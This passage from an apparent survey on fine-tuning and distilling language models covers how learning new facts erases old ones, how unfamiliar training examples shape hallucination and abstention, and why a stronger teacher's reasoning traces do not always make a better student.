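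They then made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with random ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine between the model's representations of the invented places and of real cities, measured in the last layer before any fine-tuning:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
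|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Changing the answers made little difference to the drop in performance. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the countries with invented or random labels, training on a million name-like places still lowered performance by 38 to 41 points, while training on a million identifiers lowered it by about 4.

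This is good evidence that limited capacity is not the explanation at this scale, though a model of this size was probably never close to its limit. Choosing among some 200 countries takes about eight bits, so a million answers take up roughly a megabyte, while the model's weights take up about three gigabytes.

The experiment used one small model, one kind of question and only invented places. Gekhman and colleagues had avoided invented facts because most facts that are new to a model concern subjects it already recognizes. Learning something new about Milan may affect a model differently from learning about an invented place such as Bergadena.

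### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject $x$ has an internal representation $k_x$, its key, and each answer $y$ has its unembedding $w_y$. The memory is a single matrix that adds up one product for every stored fact:

$$W = \sum_x w_{a(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad z_y(x) = w_y^\top W k_x$$

where $a(x)$ is the stored answer for subject $x$. The logit $z_y(x)$ is large if $x$'s key resembles the keys of subjects whose answer is $y$.

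An SFT step on a new fact adds one more product, $\eta\,(w_a - \bar{w})\,k_{\text{new}}^\top$, where $a$ is the new answer and $\bar{w}$ is the average unembedding under the model's current prediction. For a subject the model already knew, the logits then change by

$$\Delta z_y(x_{\text{old}}) = \eta\,\langle w_y,\; w_a - \bar{w}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys, which plays the same role as the similarity matrix in Ren and Sutherland's analysis. Suppose the keys have length one, and learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's logit relative to Italy's by 4. If Bergadena's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan's, the same update raises Greece's logit relative to Italy's by 2.8 for Milan. If Italy had led by 2, the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, the increase for Milan would be only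 0.4.

Learning about other new places that are in Italy pushes the model's answer for Milan the other way. With many new facts, most of these pushes cancel and leave a random remainder. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the remainder's typical size grows with the square root of the summed squared overlaps, so more facts and more similar facts both increase forgetting. Facts are easiest to lose when the correct answer has only a small lead over the next most likely one, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts.

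The formula doesn't fit the measured similarities when the number of facts also changes. With an average cosine of 0.45, a million random identifiers have a summed squared overlap of at least 200,000. The sum for ten thousand name-like places can't exceed 10,000, yet they did more than twice as much damage. This is probably because all these representations share a large component. The new places were spread evenly over the countries, so pushes along the shared component would have largely cancelled, and only the similarity specific to city-like names would have done damage. Kaplan and colleagues say that their account predicts only which conditions cause more forgetting, but here it predicts the wrong order unless the shared component is removed.

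Interference can also affect other kinds of questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a model trained on one text featuring the word "vermilion" then used it for the colour of human skin, sand and polluted water, in place of answers it had been confident about. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that interference depends more on shared wording than on shared meaning. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B new facts through one type of reasoning question, then tested it on variants. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

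### Hidden facts and erased facts

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the right one stored. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that when performance falls after new training, the model has often lost its alignment with the old task rather than its knowledge.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on facts about new people, with answers that resembled those in only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although none of its facts reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. They trace the collapse to a component that all the subjects' representations share. Because the new answers were concentrated in one region of the vocabulary, updates along this component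 added up, shifting every old representation in a direction that favoured the new answers. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, training undid the shift. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact, which did not reverse.

Subtracting the shared shift prevented the collapse, so the old facts were still stored. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update also restored old facts. The damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured after 50 passes is probably mostly lasting, since their models had learned all the new facts by then and had not recovered. But they didn't test whether the lost answers could be recovered.

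A model can recover some lost answers with very little training. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first and known facts last. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples throughout training worked less well. The late examples also helped with kinds of fact that they didn't cover, so the gain did not come only from relearning lost facts.

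Dang and colleagues attribute the damage to attention, the part of the network that moves information between positions in a text. After learning unknown facts, the model paid less attention to the name in the question, and keeping its attention outputs close to their earlier values reduced the damage. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), however, suggests that the damage is in the feed-forward layers, where models store many of their facts. A 44-million-parameter model was trained from scratch on invented biographies and then fine-tuned on new people. Its attention patterns stayed stable while its recall of the old people collapsed, and a toy network without attention behaved similarly.

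In that experiment the collapse came within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. By contrast, Gekhman and colleagues' model had lost very little at early stopping, even when trained only on Unknown facts. Model size may explain some of the difference, and early stopping by definition picks a point before accuracy has dropped. Including old biographies in the fine-tuning data helped Zucchet and colleagues' model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

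### Keeping old facts

The simplest precautions are to stop training early or leave out the unknown facts. Early stopping is harder when the training data cover many tasks, because the best stopping point may differ between them. Neither precaution helps a developer who wants the student to learn the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues do this with self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the student acts as its teacher. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format of the questions, and then freeze a copy. For the rest of training, they add the forward KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the student's to the SFT loss.

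The copy doesn't know the new facts, so this might seem to stop the student from learning them. But when the two terms have equal weight, the loss is lowest if the student gives half its probability to the new answer and divides the other half as the copy would. Suppose the copy gives Italy a probability of 0.5, Spain 0.4 and Greece 0.1, and the new answer is Greece. The student's target is then 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55, so Greece becomes its most likely answer while the old alternatives keep their order. (Kaplan and colleagues sharpen both sets of predictions before comparing them, which changes the exact numbers.)

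The table shows the final results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT on known facts only | none in training | 95.8% |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| SFT on attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. LoRA, which limits how the weights can change, was the best of several methods that constrain the weights instead of the predictions. This fits the associative-memory account, since a general limit on the weights doesn't specifically target the changes that disturb similar facts. Applying the penalty to only the copy's 76 most likely tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary,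 but using 76 random tokens did not help.

Training only the attention layers taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts. The model answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly and kept its other knowledge. Training only the feed-forward layers damaged existing knowledge as much as standard SFT did. Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix that training the full attention block does not prevent forgetting and that only training a single part of it does, but their tables contradict this.

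They also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after standard SFT, 85.2% after self-distillation and 86.0% after attention-only training. Standard SFT reached 86.9% after three passes, then declined. The test had only 229 questions, so standard SFT's net loss of 2.5 points is about six questions and could be chance. Before training, a judge model preferred the model's answers to reference answers 38.8% of the time. This rose to 50.5% after standard SFT, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training.

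Attention-only training is attractive to a developer who wants a student to copy a teacher's caution, since the student usually doesn't need to learn the teacher's facts too. However, Kaplan and colleagues did not measure any disposition, so it isn't clear whether the student would learn caution along with the format or fail to learn it, as with the facts.

### Willingness to guess

Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit of answering can't explain the lost facts, because a model should learn that habit equally well from random identifiers and from name-like places. This is persuasive about lost facts, but their test can't show whether the model also became more willing to guess. They only asked questions that the model had been able to answer, and a model that is more willing to guess would still say that Milan is in Italy. The habit might also depend on the kind of name, in which case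 a model could learn to answer confidently about "Loc_fcfb46ee" without doing the same for an unfamiliar town.

Some overconfidence is already present before fine-tuning. During pretraining, Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on people who weren't in its training data. The best it could do for them was to predict each birthplace or employer according to how common it was. The model did this at first, but as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about these unfamiliar people, though with less confidence than for people it knew. A possible explanation is that the model works like an associative memory, in which an unfamiliar name partly matches the keys of familiar ones and so retrieves their answers.

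Fine-tuning on facts can also make a model worse at judging what it knows. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked seven models whether they could answer various questions, then checked whether they could. SFT on facts made all seven more accurate, but six became worse at predicting their own success. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, but the probability that it gave a higher score to a question it could answer than to one it couldn't fell from 74% to 52%, where 50% is chance. Some models more often denied knowing answers they would have got right, while the larger Qwen models became overconfident. A general habit of answering would explain the overconfidence but not the denials.

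Changing the training answers can make a model guess less. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the Unknown questions, which made up half of a training set, with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the real answers. After 50 passes, its accuracy on the questions it answered was the same as at early stopping.

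The most direct evidence that unknown facts encourage guessing comes from Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*. They sorted the claims in a set of training answers by whether Qwen3-4B could consistently recall them, then trained copies of the model on versions of the answers with different shares of known claims. Every version had the same 302 refusals and 1,777 other answers. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people:

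| Share of known claims in training | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The training data contained the same number of refusals each time, so the difference must come from the other answers. Those answers also became somewhat shorter as the share of known claims fell, which may have had some effect. If they contain only claims the model knows, it can learn to refuse when it lacks the facts. But when half the claims are unknown to it, it is trained both to answer and to refuse when it lacks the facts, and it almost stops refusing. Greater caution also meant fewer supported claims. The model trained only on known claims gave 2,679 in total, compared with 4,268 for the one trained with half the claims unknown.

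## Copying the form of an answer without its substance

A fine-tuned model that doesn't know a fact usually gives some answer anyway. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that this answer tends to resemble the training answers to other questions beyond the model's knowledge. A small part of the training data can therefore determine how a student model responds whenever it doesn't know the answer.

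### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues call a training example unfamiliar if its answer depends on something the model did not learn in pretraining. For familiar examples, pretraining has already connected the question with the answer, and SFT can build on that connection. Without it, the model has to memorize each answer separately, which is slow, as Gekhman and colleagues found. There is a quicker way to lower the loss, which is to learn what the answers to unfamiliar questions look like on average and predict that every time. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess":

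$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, and $s_i$ is the target answer to question $x_i$ in SFT, or the reward function in reinforcement learning. The distribution $P$ over answers does not depend on the question.

When a model has no information about the answers in SFT, it minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose a training set has 100 questions about the birthplaces of people the model has no information about. The answer is London for 30 of them, Paris for 20, and a different town for each of the other 50. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 52 places has an average loss of 3.95. If it learns to give London 0.30, Paris 0.20 and every other town 0.01, its loss falls to 2.99, though it still can't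 match any person to a birthplace. Zucchet and colleagues' model did much the same early in pretraining.

### Changing the guess

Kang and colleagues tested whether a model defaults to this guess on new unfamiliar questions. They trained Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with answers A to D. They chose half of the training questions to be unfamiliar, meaning that the pretrained model gave the right letter a probability below about 0.70. In one version of the training set, all four letters were equally common as targets. In the other, the target was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half.

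Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. The models differed only in their training targets for unfamiliar examples, so those targets must have caused the shift.

The same method can teach a model to say that it doesn't know. The researchers used trivia questions from TriviaQA and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six of the pretrained model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. A model trained on the true answers to all the questions gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions mostly answered familiar test questions correctly, and declined to answer more often as questions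 became less familiar. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned without regard to familiarity, and its behaviour did not depend on whether it knew the answer.

The "I don't know" answers have to be on questions that the student can't answer. A stronger teacher's admissions of ignorance are on the wrong questions, because the teacher knows many things the student doesn't. If the student trains on the teacher's text unchanged, most of the examples unfamiliar to it have confident answers, so its blind guess on an unfamiliar question is a confident answer too.

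Leo Gao made a similar argument in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). A person with more common sense than a model asks fewer questions than the model should. A model trained to imitate that person also asks few questions, guesses what it doesn't know, and acts as confidently as if it knew. The gap can also be in ability. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies will use a calculator too rarely. Gao is especially concerned that the model gives no sign that anything is missing.

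Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved a general version of this for agents that learn by imitation. If the teacher sees the full situation $s$ and the student sees only a part of it, $o = f(s)$, then a student that imitates as well as it can learns

$$\pi_S(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_T(s) \mid f(s) = o\right]$$

This is the teacher's average behaviour over all the situations the student can't tell apart. The blind guess is the extreme case, in which the student can't tell any unfamiliar questions apart.

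A student that imitates a teacher with more information can do much worse than it could without a teacher. In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses among four doors. One needs a long code and has a reward of 1 behind it. The other three open freely, but one has a reward of 2 behind it and two have a penalty of 2, and their positions change each time. The teacher knows where the reward of 2 is and always opens that door. A student that can't see this learns to pick one of the three at random, for an average of −0.67. Entering the code every time would earn 1, but the student never learns to do this because the teacher never does it. Similarly, "I don't know" is often the best answer for a student, but a knowledgeable teacher has little reason to give it.

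Weihs and colleagues trained a student to imitate its teacher only where the student could predict the teacher's actions well, and to learn from rewards elsewhere. This worked better than imitation or reinforcement learning alone across a range of games and navigation tasks.

### Rewards for not answering

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to abstain. The blind guess is then whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions, so it depends on how the developer scores wrong answers and abstentions. Kang and colleagues compared two schemes. On a four-choice question, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, which gives these averages:

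| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Average for a random guess | What the model learned to do on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | −3 | −1.75 | guess |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | −1.75 | abstain |

Under the second scheme, answering is worthwhile only if the model has at least a 60% chance of being right. The results on TriviaQA were similar. Reinforcement learning can reward abstaining only if the model sometimes does it, so Kang and colleagues started from models that already abstained 40 to 50% of the time after SFT.

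Long answers are harder, because the model should leave out the details it doesn't know and keep the rest. Kang and colleagues gave each true claim in an answer +2 and each false one −3. Checking every claim against outside sources was too slow, so they trained a reward model to predict the scores. But a reward model can also guess blindly. It learned to rate unfamiliar claims as true if all its unfamiliar training examples were true, and as false if they were all false.

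This matters if the reward model learns from a more knowledgeable model's answers. Many of the claims it can't verify are then true, and it may learn to trust such claims in general. If it learns from answers by a model with the same knowledge as itself, the claims it can't verify are mostly false. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers by GPT-3.5 and one on answers by Llama 2 7B, then used each to train Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and plot summaries. The table shows the average share of true claims:

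| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama's answers | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model invented a furry yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model in the last row wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets. Overall, that model made far fewer false claims than the SFT model and at least as many true ones. But its reward model had also been trained on text much like the text it later scored, so caution about unfamiliar claims may not explain the whole improvement.

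The blind guess describes how a model answers entirely unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues note that many real questions are partly familiar, and that they fine-tuned each model for a single task. The account also fits best when training is short. After 50 passes, Gekhman and colleagues' models had memorized even the Unknown examples and could reproduce their answers instead of giving an average one.

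### Small models that sounded like ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers said their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes training GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. Most of this text came from about 50,000 dialogues that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

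The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% with only 20 million tokens of training data. But the content was often wrong. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, a model produced an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but nearly every difference was false.

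Tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving showed little or no improvement, however much of this data the models had trained on. Larger base models did better. Targeted data also helped, as Gudibande and colleagues showed by training LLaMA on 6,000 trivia questions that ChatGPT had written and answered in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The version published a year later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), adds a similar experiment on summarizing, with 200,000 of ChatGPT's summaries. The table gives the percentage of factual questions answered correctly and a score for how many words a news summary shares with a reference summary:

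| Model | Training data | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | general conversations | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | general conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

These results are less bleak than the paper's title. Training on general conversations closed over a third of the 7-billion-parameter model's gap to ChatGPT in summarizing, which doesn't fit Gudibande and colleagues' statement that such training improved no benchmark. The fall on factual questions may also overstate the loss of knowledge. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and a model trained to chat will often fail that test even when its answer contains the right fact. Training on 6,000 trivia questions more likely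 taught LLaMA to give short answers from its existing knowledge than taught it many of the facts in the test. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use the knowledge it already has.

Gudibande and colleagues' pessimism has not held up for mathematics and programming. Ordinary SFT on a stronger model's solutions made Diao and colleagues' largest student much better at mathematics, and Huang and colleagues' student improved at programming once it wrote the stylistic passages itself. These students were stronger to begin with, and they trained on written-out reasoning in a specific field instead of general conversation, so their success is consistent with what Gudibande and colleagues found about targeted data. The warning about facts has held up better, since models still learn new facts slowly, and learning them can damage their knowledge of old ones.

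Gudibande and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's low toxicity carried over to the models trained to imitate it. They prompted the models with text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations, and scored the output with an automatic classifier. LLaMA-13B became less toxic as it trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, and it learned to decline requests in a similar way to ChatGPT. The researchers conclude that a developer can cheaply copy another model's persona and safety behaviour.

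This is early and quite weak evidence that a model can learn something like a value from another model's text even when it doesn't learn that model's knowledge. The comparison was with a raw pretrained model, which had not been trained to be polite, so training on almost any courteous text might have had the same effect. Toxicity also depends largely on wording, which these models copied best. The test didn't require them to choose between two aims.

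### The robot that learns to drop the blocks

Imitation can also fail when the student knows everything it needs to but can't do what the teacher does. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, gives an example in *Against mimicry*. A person stacks some blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses. A robot that learns by imitation can stack the blocks only if it takes ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The table compares two things it could learn:

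| Outcome | Person | Robot that stacks slowly | Robot that always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked in 3 seconds | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Stacked in 10 seconds | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Collapsed | 5% | 0% | 100% |

By most measures of similarity, the robot that always fails is closer to the person than the slow robot is. It does the same thing as the person 5% of the time, and the slow robot never does. The reverse KL divergence from the person's behaviour is 3.0 for the failing robot and infinite for the slow one. SFT on the person's attempts also favours failure, because the robot can't make the fast successes any more likely and can only lower its loss by making collapses more likely.

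The analogy isn't exact, because a language model can write any sentence its teacher can. But the student may lack the computation behind the sentence. Suppose a teacher can multiply two large numbers internally and states only the product. A student that copies this will state a wrong number just as confidently. It might have found the right one by writing out the steps, but the teacher never shows them, just as the person in the analogy never stacks the blocks slowly.

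The example depends on a measure that rates a slow success as no closer to a fast success than any other outcome is. A measure that rated the two as similar would favour the slow robot, but such a measure is hard to define for text in general. Christiano's most obvious alternative is to reward good results instead of similarity. Imitation is appealing for safety because an AI copying a person seems unlikely to do anything the person wouldn't do, and rewarding results gives up much of that appeal.

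In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the demonstrator should adapt to the learner. An evaluator, itself an AI, tries to tell the person's attempts from the robot's. The robot tries to pass for the person, while the person must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for the robot. In the blocks example, the evaluator soon learns that only the person finishes in three seconds, so the person slows down to ten seconds, giving the robot a successful attempt it can copy.

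This works only if the person and the robot can do the task in ways the evaluator can't tell apart. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, they have no shared way to cross the room. The person also needs to understand how the evaluator could identify them, which may be difficult when the task is writing an explanation rather than stacking blocks.

Researchers have since built teachers that adapt in related ways. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024), the teacher has information the student lacks, such as the exact distance to each obstacle when the student has only a camera. The teacher earns less reward when its actions differ from what the student would do, so it learns behaviour the student can imitate. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The teacher receives both a problem and its solution,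 and training rewards it for explanations that help a student get from one to the other.

### Learning how a principled answer sounds

A student could treat a teacher's values the way Kang and colleagues' models treated unfamiliar questions. Suppose a teacher asks before deleting files whenever there are signs that someone else still uses them, and such signs are present 70% of the time. A student that can't interpret those signs gets the lowest loss by asking with 70% probability in every case, in the teacher's words. It then asks as often as the teacher overall, but it makes the same choice as the teacher only 58% of the time and deletes 30% of the files that the teacher would have asked about.

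Such a fallback isn't always bad. If the training data contain careful answers to the cases that the student finds unfamiliar, the student may also be careful in other unfamiliar cases without understanding why. That could be enough for an agent that is about to delete something. It would work less well where caution does harm, for example when someone urgently needs help with a legitimate request. Kang and colleagues tested only factual questions and summaries, so it remains to be shown that a disposition such as caution carries over to unfamiliar cases the way "I don't know" does.

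A student can match the teacher's overall rate of careful answers by learning only how often to give them, without learning the teacher's reasons. A better test uses pairs of unfamiliar cases that differ only in the fact that should decide them, such as whether anyone still uses the files. A student that has learned only how a careful answer sounds will treat the two cases alike, when the teacher's reasons would lead it to decide them differently.

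## Why the strongest teacher is not always the best

Researchers have tested imitation of stronger models most thoroughly on reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its final answer. Traces from a stronger teacher often don't produce a better student, even though that teacher solves more problems. The explanation also matters for teaching values, because a developer who wants to pass on a strong model's judgement has to choose a teacher and which of its texts to use.

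### The small-model learnability gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. They made two comparisons. One was between long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, which explores and doubts its own steps, and short traces by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other was between a large teacher with 72 billion parameters and a small one with 3 billion. In each comparison they kept only the problems that both teachers solved. The table gives the students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

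| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
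| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with at most 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap.

The evidence about the teacher's size is weaker. Both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large teacher. The smallest student scored 3.5 points lower with it, but that gap comes mostly from five questions on AMC 2023, which has only 40 questions yet counts as much towards the average as MATH, which has thousands. With pairs of Llama and Gemma teachers, the differences for small students were mostly under 2 points, and sometimes favoured the larger teacher and sometimes the smaller.

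Li and colleagues propose mix distillation as a remedy. The student trains on one part long traces to four parts short ones, or on one part text from a large teacher to four parts from a small one. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 with mixed lengths and 45.8 with mixed teachers, higher than with any of the four kinds of text alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the easier text keeps the training data close to what the student would write, so the student can also learn from the harder text.

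### The score before training

These comparisons don't include the students' scores before training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiment on the Qwen students with Li and colleagues' data and code, and included those scores. In most cases, training had made the student worse. The original comparison therefore mostly shows which text harmed the students less.

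This also casts doubt on mix distillation. Li and colleagues' code used batches of 20 examples for the mixtures and 2 for everything else, so the students trained on mixtures received a tenth as many weight updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the same batch size throughout, training on the large teacher's text alone worked at least as well as training on the mixture. The mixture may have helped mainly by changing the student less. Their test isn't an exact check of the original result, because it used a student with 7 billion parameters and the original gains were in students with 3 billion.

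Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks on which training would help. They chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average when the prompt included a few worked examples. Each teacher contributed every training problem it solved, whether or not the other teacher solved it too. Averaging their results over the 15 tasks gives:

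| Student | Before training | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

(The scores before training also cover the problems later used for training, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest.)

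Here training helped a great deal, and long traces were slightly better than short ones even for the smallest student. But that student still did 4.5 points better with the smaller teacher. Kajitsuka and colleagues also checked whether, on each task, the weaker teacher gave the smallest students an advantage that faded as students got larger. Among tasks on which training reliably helped, they found this pattern in eight of 11 when the teachers differed in size, but in only two of ten when the traces differed in length. They conclude that the gap does not consistently dominate. That seems right for trace length, but less so for teacher size in very small students. Most results come from a single run with about 100 test questions per task, so results on individual tasks are noisy.

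The gap disappeared when one teacher was much better at the task. On a puzzle that requires filling in missing closing brackets, the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 of the training problems and the 14-billion-parameter one solved 49, and the larger teacher's students scored 18.5 points higher on average. When the training data was limited to the 44 problems both teachers had solved, the average difference shrank to about 3 points. The larger teacher's advantage came mostly from supplying more correct examples.

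Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend first checking whether training improves the student at all. If it does, and one teacher is much better at the task, a developer should use that teacher. If the teachers are about equally good, the developer can choose by cost or trace length. A large gap between the teacher's and student's scores when both are given a few examples suggests that training will help, and it is easy to measure. On three tasks where this gap was between 20 and 30 points, the results were unreliable. On one of them, an object-counting task, the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher.

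### Too little capacity?

Training a student on a strong teacher's traces could fail because the student has too few parameters to carry out the reasoning, because it assigns the text too low a probability, or because the traces are too long. All three problems often occur together in small students, so the most useful experiments isolate one of them.

A student's size alone does not determine how much trouble it has with long traces. Li and colleagues found a much smaller gap between training on long and short traces in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specializes in mathematics, than in the general model of the same size. They suspect that small models have trouble because they lack knowledge of the subject.

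Large students can also learn badly from a capable teacher. In *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-70B on correct traces by QwQ, a model less than half its size. The student's score on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 68.0 to 65.3. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) paired 11 teachers with five students and trained each pair on 5,000 mathematics problems. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 66.7 after learning from GPT-OSS-120B and 76.8 after learning from a Qwen3 teacher with only 4 billion parameters, though the two teachers were about equally good at the problems. Across all the pairs, a teacher's own score only weakly predicted how well its students did, and its size barely predicted it at all.

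Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, offer some evidence that a student's capacity limits what it can learn from a teacher. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions, sampled at a high temperature, which makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. Doubling the data from 50,000 to 100,000 solutions did not improve the student's score on AIME 2024 and added 2.8 points on AIME 2025. They attribute this to the student's limited ability to absorb such varied text. But the same student scored higher when it trained first on 50,000 low-temperature solutions and then on 50,000 high-temperature ones, reaching 85.2 and 81.3 on the two tests, compared with 83.1 and 78.9 for 100,000 high-temperature solutions. Much of the apparent limit therefore depended on which solutions the student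 trained on and in what order.

### Too improbable?

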